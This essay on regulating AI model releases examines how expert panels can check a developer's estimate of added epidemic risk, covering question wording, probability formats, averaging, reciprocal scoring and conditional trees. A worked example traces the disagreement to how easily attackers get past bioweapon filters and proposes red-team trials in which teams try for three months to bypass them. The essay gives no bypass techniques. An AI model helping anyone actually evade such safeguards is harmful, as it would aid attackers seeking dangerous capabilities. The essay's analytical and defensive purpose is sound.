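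Deciding by lottery also fixes the misleading subtraction, because the lottery's outcome doesn't depend on test results. The drawback is that the decision-maker must sometimes take an option that the forecasts say is worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this inefficiency with other mechanisms. For catastrophic risks, taking the worse option at random is very hard to defend. If a release adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that kills a million people, a 1-in-100 chance of allowing it causes 100 deaths on average.

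A safer lottery would only hold models back. The regulator might randomly delay one in 20 of the releases it was about to approve, and forecasters could estimate the risk given each result. In the example with the tests, they would answer 1.5% if the model is released and 1% if it is delayed, and the 0.5-point difference would be a real effect of the release. But they would learn nothing about the two points that a release would add after bad tests, because models with bad tests would never enter the lottery. This lottery also wouldn't satisfy the theorem, which requires every option to have a chance of being chosen.

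Forecasters may answer honestly without any lottery if they answer at the same time and can't see one another's answers. *Eliciting Social Knowledge* finds that a fixed rule can then elicit honest forecasts, because each person is unsure which option the combined answers will select. Abaluck's independent evaluators might meet that requirement, unless they are so alike that each can predict the others' answers. The result also depends on technical conditions and on a common prior, meaning participants start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

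### Asking later, or asking about an intervention

A simpler way to reduce what forecasters infer from a release is to ask them just before the decision, when they know everything the developer knows. An evaluator that has read the good test results would put the risk at 1.5% with the release and at 1% if something irrelevant, such as a billing fault, stopped it. Abaluck proposes access to internal records mainly to make the forecasts more accurate, but this access would also bring the difference between the two forecasts closer to the release's causal effect on the risk.

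The access would have to be nearly complete, though. If managers had doubts that they never wrote down, the evaluator would still learn something from a decision to hold the model back. And a regulator that wants a warning a year before the release can't wait for tests that nobody has run yet.

The other approach is to ask about an intervention instead of an event. A panel could estimate the risk if a court ordered the release, and again if a court blocked it, in both cases for reasons unrelated to the model's safety. Before the tests, the right answers in the example are 3.75% and 2.5%, and the difference is the true average effect of 1.25 percentage points. This approach only requires rewording the question and needs no lottery, so it is probably the most practical of these remedies.

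The proposal's weakness is that at most one of the two court orders can happen, and usually neither will, so the outcome can't show who was right. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes using market-like mechanisms for real-world decisions as generally hard, and discusses a recent design that pays forecasters even when nobody can verify the outcome. That design requires forecasters to share a common prior, which seems unlikely here given how widely they have disagreed about epidemic risk.

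### What happens if the model stays unreleased

Even a well-worded question about an intervention has to specify what happens instead of the release. If Abaluck's condition isn't met, OpenAI might have released GPT-7 with the enhanced safeguards, released it a day after the deadline, used it only internally or never finished it. A regulator deciding whether to require safeguards needs the forecast for the first case, and one considering a ban needs the forecast for the last.

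Rival companies complicate all of these forecasts because they may soon release models with the same capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Suppose a new capability adds 1.2 percentage points of risk a year from the day any company releases it. Holding the first model back then avoids only 0.3 points in the first year if a rival is three months behind, or 0.9 points if the rival is nine months behind.

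Holding a model back may also slow the rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Anthropic has said that competitors train on its models' output. If the rival in the first case needed six months instead of three because it had less to copy, the avoided risk would be 0.6 points. A panel therefore has to forecast the rival's response before it can forecast the effect of the release, and it would help to ask the panel about that response separately.

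### Six weeks' delay, two or three days' difference

The developer's own response also matters. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, according to modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

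Lifland explicitly assumes that Anthropic's own research and development continues while pretraining waits. That, rather than the work of rivals, could explain much of the shortfall of 39 or 40 days. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes how this can happen under a limit on pretraining. Companies keep finding better training methods that they can't yet use, and catch up quickly once the limit ends. They can also keep improving their existing models through later stages of training.

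Other ways of slowing down have much larger estimated effects. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that applying this wait throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power used for capabilities research would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

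These estimates aren't strictly comparable because they concern different milestones, and they all come from one group or its model. The group also expects very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its forecasters said that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Still, if a question specified only "if Anthropic slows down", forecasters who agreed on everything else could answer two days or a year.

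A short delay can also reduce risk through the work done during it. Suppose the next model's dangerous capabilities would add one percentage point of risk a year. Getting those capabilities 2 to 3 days later would avoid 0.005 to 0.008 points. But Anthropic said it postponed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. If six weeks of that work made the model a tenth less dangerous, the work would avoid 0.1 points in the first year, at least 12 times as much as the delay itself.

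## A redesigned panel, worked through for one release

A panel can check a developer's figure only if its members answer the same question as the developer. None of the panels described so far did, and Abaluck's sample question, which comes closest, has no baseline. An invented release can illustrate what a better panel would involve.

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that releasing its new model would add a 1 in 100,000 chance of a human-caused epidemic that starts within a year and kills at least 100,000 people. The regulator convenes 30 panelists and gives them the developer's confidential test results. Their answers centre on 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times as high. The developer's figure implies at least one expected death from the release, and the panel's implies at least 20.

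### The questions

The panelists use the developer's outcome and horizon. If the regulator borrowed a forecast about a different event, such as 800 million deaths, nobody would know how to convert it into a forecast about 100,000 deaths without risking an error larger than the gap. The one-year limit applies to when the epidemic starts. Otherwise, a pathogen that attackers spread in the eleventh month would have only weeks to kill 100,000 people.

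Each panelist makes two forecasts of the risk, one assuming a court orders the release and one assuming a court blocks it, so that the release doesn't count as evidence of good test results. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recommend similar wording for questions about government policy. Their forecasters assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same in the short run. If the policy were delayed, as with a mask mandate a year away, forecasters would also have to guess how the pandemic would develop in the meantime.

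Karger and colleagues mainly compare the forecast given the policy with an ordinary forecast, which includes some chance that the policy happens anyway. This comparison would be a mistake for a planned release. If the release is 90% likely, the ordinary forecast already includes nine tenths of the model's marginal risk, so subtracting it from the forecast given release would leave only one tenth. The panelists therefore need to make a separate forecast of the risk without the release, an alternative that Karger and colleagues also describe.

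They do all this for two baselines, so each of them makes four forecasts. In the first, rivals' models stay on the market. This baseline is the relevant one for deciding about this release, and the developer used it for its figure of 1 in 100,000. In the second, no comparable model exists anywhere, so the figure doesn't shrink just because competitors have already released something similar.

The panelists also assume that the developer keeps to a dated list of safeguards, that rivals keep theirs, and that no new laws take effect. Without these assumptions, two panelists who agreed about the model could give different answers because one expected a law on screening DNA orders. But they have to allow for the possibility that the safeguards don't work. A listed safeguard may not even be running, as Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon filters showed.

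Finally, the panelists estimate four quantities separately, as the experts did for the ransomware calculation. These are the number of serious attempts that use the model, the chance of getting past its safeguards, the chance that its help makes the difference between failure and a working pathogen, and the chance that the pathogen kills at least 100,000 people.

### Ten in a million

If the yearly risk without the release is 0.3%, as in the biorisk study, the developer's figure would raise it to 0.301% and the panel's to 0.32%. A panelist who rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent would answer 0.3% with or without the release, so the release would appear to add no risk.

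Whole numbers are easier to work with than small percentages. A risk of 0.3% is 3,000 in a million, so panelists could start from 3,000 and say how many more or fewer epidemics they would expect in a million such years if the developer released the model. The developer's answer is 10 more and the panel's is 200 more. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that such frequencies may work better than percentages for probabilities below 1%. It also advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because people may see 1 in 700 as a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

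The format can change the answers enormously. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, described one case in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median for AI fell 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

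When the researchers later removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant "extremely unlikely" without having a particular number in mind.

That follow-up changed both the format and the examples at once. Persoskie and Downs (2015), in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, tested them separately in three experiments. People gave very different estimates depending on whether they answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000". Showing them example risks for comparison tended to curb gross overestimates of rare events, but it did not reduce the difference between formats.

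One possible reason for the format effect is that "1 in X" sounds worse. Pighin et al. (2023) describe an experiment that gave people almost the same COVID-19 rate in two formats. People were less willing to holiday in a country where "1 in 3811" people had the disease than in one where 26 in 100,000 did. Someone who finds "1 in X" alarming may pick a larger X to express the same level of worry.

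As of September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute had not tried this test on superforecasters or experts. An employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought both groups would be less affected, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect would have to be much smaller, since even a ten-thousandth of a 600,000-fold shift is 60-fold, three times the gap between the panel and the developer.

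### What might help

People tend to overestimate the frequency of rare causes of death and underestimate that of common ones, as Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. Panelists could practise on rare events with known frequencies to find out whether they do this too. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that someone in the US dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed below 1 in a million, then heard the lightning figure and raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

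Researchers can also use questions like this to test how accurate the answers from each format are. Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that was doing this. Among the few hundred people's forecasts collected so far, some formats had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

Until there is a proven format, the regulator can at least measure how the format affects its own panel's answers. Half the panelists could answer in percentages and half in numbers per million. With 15 people in each half and answers that typically vary by a factor of ten, the two halves could easily differ by up to about fivefold by chance. A larger difference would suggest that the format was affecting the answers. The list of examples should also extend well below 1 in 100,000, so that the developer's figure isn't the lowest number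 on the page.

Asking for many conditional probabilities brings other problems. The medical experts in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) worked on cancer of the oesophagus, which is rare in the Netherlands, and struggled to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics. When they marked several probabilities on one line, they seemed to space the marks to look good. Having them choose between lotteries, a common way to elicit probabilities, took far too long. The panel should therefore be asked few questions, each with its own scale.

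Relying on the four steps is probably the most useful precaution. Most people have a better feel for the difference between 1% and 20% than between 10 and 200 in a million.

### Turning 30 answers into one

Suppose 12 of the panelists answer 1 in 5,000, seven answer 1 in 500, seven answer 1 in 50,000, two answer 1 in 50, and two answer 1 in 500,000. The table gives three summaries of their answers.

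| Summary | Added risk | Expected deaths (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |
| Ordinary mean | 1 in 530 | 188 |

The regulator calculates the geometric mean by multiplying all 30 answers together and taking the 30th root, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. It matches the median here because the answers are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary mean is more than nine times as high, and the two most worried panelists account for 71% of it.

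If those two had answered 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 50, the mean would be 1 in 72, the geometric mean would be about 1 in 4,300, and the median wouldn't change. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. It also can't include an answer from a panelist who thinks the release would lower the risk, perhaps by drawing users away from a less careful rival. The median can handle both kinds of answer.

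There is still a good argument for the mean. If the regulator thinks each panelist is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability for calculating expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the expected harm would be at least $1.9 billion using the mean and $200 million using the median, so the choice between them could decide whether a model passes the FRONTIER Act's benefit test.

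The median is better for challenging the developer's figure, because one or two alarmed panelists can't create the gap by themselves. Taking the median of the 2022 tournament's forecasts also improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters on the questions that have resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The regulator should publish the mean as well, and the developer should say which kind of average its own figure is.

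### Whether the gap is just noise

A different 30 people would have given a somewhat different answer. The spread of these answers has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so the standard error of their average order of magnitude is

1 ÷ √30 = 0.18 orders of magnitude

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 0.36 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.3 (10^0.36). The range runs from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 2,200. The developer's figure is 1.3 orders of magnitude below the panel's, or seven standard errors, so chance in who joined the panel can't explain the gap.

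A shared bias, caused by the format or a frightening news story, could make every panelist's answer 20 times too high, and the spread would look exactly the same. Hiring another 300 panelists would narrow the range without bringing it any closer to the truth.

### Why waiting won't settle it

Forecasters normally find out who was right by waiting. For risks this small, that would take centuries.

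Take an easier case than the example, with two forecasts of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per release, and suppose the higher one is right. An epidemic is ten times as likely under the higher forecast, so each epidemic multiplies the odds in its favour by 10. Each release without an epidemic multiplies them by 0.9999 ÷ 0.99999, which is a tiny step in the other direction. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the average evidence from one release is

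0.0001 × ln(10) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 ÷ 0.99999) = 0.000230 − 0.000090 = 0.000140

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20), or about 3.0. Dividing this by the unrounded average gives about 21,000 releases. At the 25 releases a year assumed earlier, that would take about 850 years, with about two epidemics in that time.

Even then, investigators would have to work out which epidemics the releases caused, because at a background rate of 0.3% a year, two or three unrelated epidemics would happen over the same period.

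The wider gap in the example would take less time to detect. If the panel's 1 in 5,000 is right, the evidence would favour it over the developer's figure by 20 to 1 after an average of 7,300 releases, or nearly 300 years.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Researchers have proposed several substitutes.

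### Scoring forecasters on more frequent events

Abaluck would use the same template for questions that resolve often, including ones about security incidents short of disaster, signs that models can copy themselves, and results on persuasion tests. For this release, panelists could forecast how many safeguard bypasses outsiders will report in the first three months.

This would expose panelists who are careless or badly calibrated, but a good score might say little about the catastrophe question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had no significant correlation with how much long-term risk they forecast. So the institute couldn't use the scores to tell whether the worried or the relaxed forecasters were more credible.

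Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen. A panelist could likewise build a good record by always forecasting that nothing will go wrong.

### Conditional trees

The intermediate events are more useful if their outcomes would change people's minds about the main question. A conditional tree is a branching set of such events, with a forecast of the main outcome for each branch. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of building these trees.

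The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. Each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change their forecast. The researchers turned these into 75 questions with clear resolution rules. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of extinction risk would be if it did or didn't happen.

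From these answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster should expect to learn from the answer. A question scores low if it is about an event that would greatly change the forecast but almost certainly won't happen. They compared 13 of the new questions with the ten most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

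The best new question asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible, while the best question from the platforms scored 0.28%. The new questions were far better, but even the best of them would leave most of the uncertainty in place. The study was also small and took a lot of labour, and the eight people rating the questions were relatively sceptical of AI risk.

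Another of the institute's projects, which Rodriguez and Harris discussed with Karger, was more discouraging. It brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and another that put it at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic. They expected that, by 2030, the most helpful short-term question would narrow the roughly 25-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

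A dispute about one release within one year should be easier to resolve, since more of it depends on facts people can test now. For example, the tree might start with whether independent testers can get past the safeguards. Suppose a panelist whose forecast is 1 in 5,000 gives this a 50% chance and would move down to 1 in 100,000 if the testers failed. That panelist must move up to about 1 in 2,600 if they succeed, because the two forecasts have to average out to the current one. The regulator can check for this consistency without waiting for an epidemic.

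### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring does not use outcomes. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters with strong records into two groups, and each forecaster tries to predict the median forecast of the other group. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same and report an honest answer.

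In the first study, people were randomly assigned to different scoring methods for questions whose answers would later be known. People scored on how well they predicted one another's forecasts were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths by predicting one another's forecasts. Their ranking of the policies held up reasonably well in hindsight, but nobody could check the estimates directly.

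The method can fail if forecasters expect one another to be lazy. If everyone thinks the others will copy the first number from a web search, copying it wins the prize. Karger and colleagues try to prevent this by recruiting people who care about their reputations and requiring them to contribute to group discussions.

Another problem is that a panelist who uses information nobody else has would move further from the other group's median. If the other group had 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them would miss it is only 0.5%. But the panel of 30 would be split into two groups of 15, which raises that chance to 21%. The regulator should therefore require panelists to share everything they find, but not their forecasts, with both groups.

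The prize would also need to be scored on a different scale. On an ordinary probability scale, a panelist who answered 1 in 100,000 when the other group's median was 1 in 5,000 would miss by only 0.019 percentage points and lose almost nothing. Measuring the miss in orders of magnitude would fix this.

A shared bias is harder to fix. If the format made both groups' answers 20 times too high, the groups could still predict each other's answers accurately and win prizes. In the 2022 tournament, the people best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That might mean the lower forecasts were better, but guessing what others think is a different skill from estimating the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

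### Tracing the gap to one step

The regulator can't use any of these substitutes to confirm the panel's 1 in 5,000, but it can still find out why that figure differs from the developer's. The table uses the baseline in which rivals' models are present.

| Step | Developer | Panel | Panel ÷ developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts in a year that use the model | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards | 1% | 20% | 20 |
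| Chance that the model's help makes the difference to producing a working pathogen | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Chance that the pathogen kills at least 100,000 people | 5% | 3.3% | 0.67 |
| Added risk | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 20 |

The panel's figure for each step is the geometric mean of the panelists' estimates, because multiplying these means gives the geometric mean of the panelists' totals. The medians for each step may not multiply to the median total.

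The small disagreements in the first and last rows cancel out, so the gap between the two totals comes from the disagreement about safeguards. Under the second baseline, where no comparable model exists, the developer and the panel would both raise the third row from 1% to 10%, since attackers would have no good substitute. The totals would become 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500, still 20 times apart, so the disagreement isn't about what rivals offer.

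Suppose the regulator now asks both sides for their reasons. The developer's 1% comes from testers who each had 40 hours to get past the filters, while the panelists assumed attackers would keep trying for months. Both sides calculated correctly, but only the panelists' assumption describes a determined attacker.

### What the regulator does next

The regulator could hire 20 independent teams, give each an ordinary customer's access, and let them try for three months to get help with harmless tasks that the filters treat as dangerous. If the developer's 1% is right, the chance that no team succeeds is 82%. If the panel's 20% is right, four teams should succeed on average, and the chance that none do is 1%.

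If no team succeeded, the result would favour the developer's figure over the panel's by about 70 to 1, while four successes would favour the panel's by more than 5,000 to 1. In three months, twenty teams could provide evidence that would take thousands of releases to gather if the regulator waited for epidemics. The test would be less precise about other values. If the true rate were 5%, all 20 teams would still fail 36% of the time. The teams may also be more or less skilled than real attackers, and if they share techniques, their results will be weaker evidence than 20 independent tries.

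While the test runs, the developer could limit the model to customers it has vetted. If four teams succeed, the regulator can put 20% into the developer's calculation and leave the other three steps unchanged, which gives 1 in 5,000. The developer would then have to improve the safeguards and repeat the test, or accept the higher figure. If no team succeeds, the panelists should see the results and answer again.

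### What the design still can't do

The panel draws attention to disagreements, so an error that the developer and the panel share can go unnoticed. Both put the third step at 1%, but perhaps neither has good evidence for it. If the right figure is 10%, both totals are ten times too low, and the table would not show it. The regulator should therefore look at the evidence for every step, including the steps everyone agrees on.

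The four steps also describe only deliberate attacks by people using the developer's service. They leave out people who steal the model and run it without safeguards, accidents in laboratories that use it for legitimate work, and anything the model might do on its own. The one-year horizon excludes most of the later harm from a stolen copy. Panelists could estimate these risks separately, but they would need more questions, and some of the steps involved would be harder to test than a filter.

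Finding enough panelists would be difficult too, as the biorisk study's low response rate suggests. With 25 releases a year, the regulator would need 750 sets of answers from people with the right expertise, access to confidential files and no conflict of interest. It would probably have to reserve the full panel for the most capable models.

Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk modelling although there is no consensus on what that is. They also say that getting well-calibrated estimates from experts remains difficult. A panel of this kind wouldn't remove that difficulty.

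### Questioning the assumptions without adopting the number

The regulator should probably use the panel to question the developer's assumptions, not adopt 1 in 5,000 as the model's risk. That total could change by a large factor depending on the format of the question, and by a factor of nine depending on which average is used. No outcome is likely to show whether it was right. The panel's 20% estimate for the safeguards is also only an opinion, but a test can show within months whether it is roughly correct.

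A binding number would also create bad incentives. If the law blocked any model whose panel median exceeded 1 in 10,000, a developer could gain as much by getting sympathetic people onto the panel as by making the model safer.

The main objection is that some assumptions can't be tested. No trial can establish how many groups will attempt an attack next year, so a developer could defend a low estimate indefinitely. The regulator would still have to decide, and ignoring the panel would in practice mean accepting the developer's number.

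One answer is to check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If a typical epidemic of this kind killed 100,000 people, the expected harm would be $10 million by the developer's figure and $200 million by the panel's, and a model with $20 billion in benefits would pass the FRONTIER Act's test either way. If a typical epidemic killed 100 million people, the expected harm would be $10 billion by the developer's figure and $200 billion by the panel's, so the model would pass only if the regulator used the developer's figure. In that case the regulator could require the developer to produce better evidence for the disputed step or to add enough protection for the model to pass with the panel's estimate of that step.
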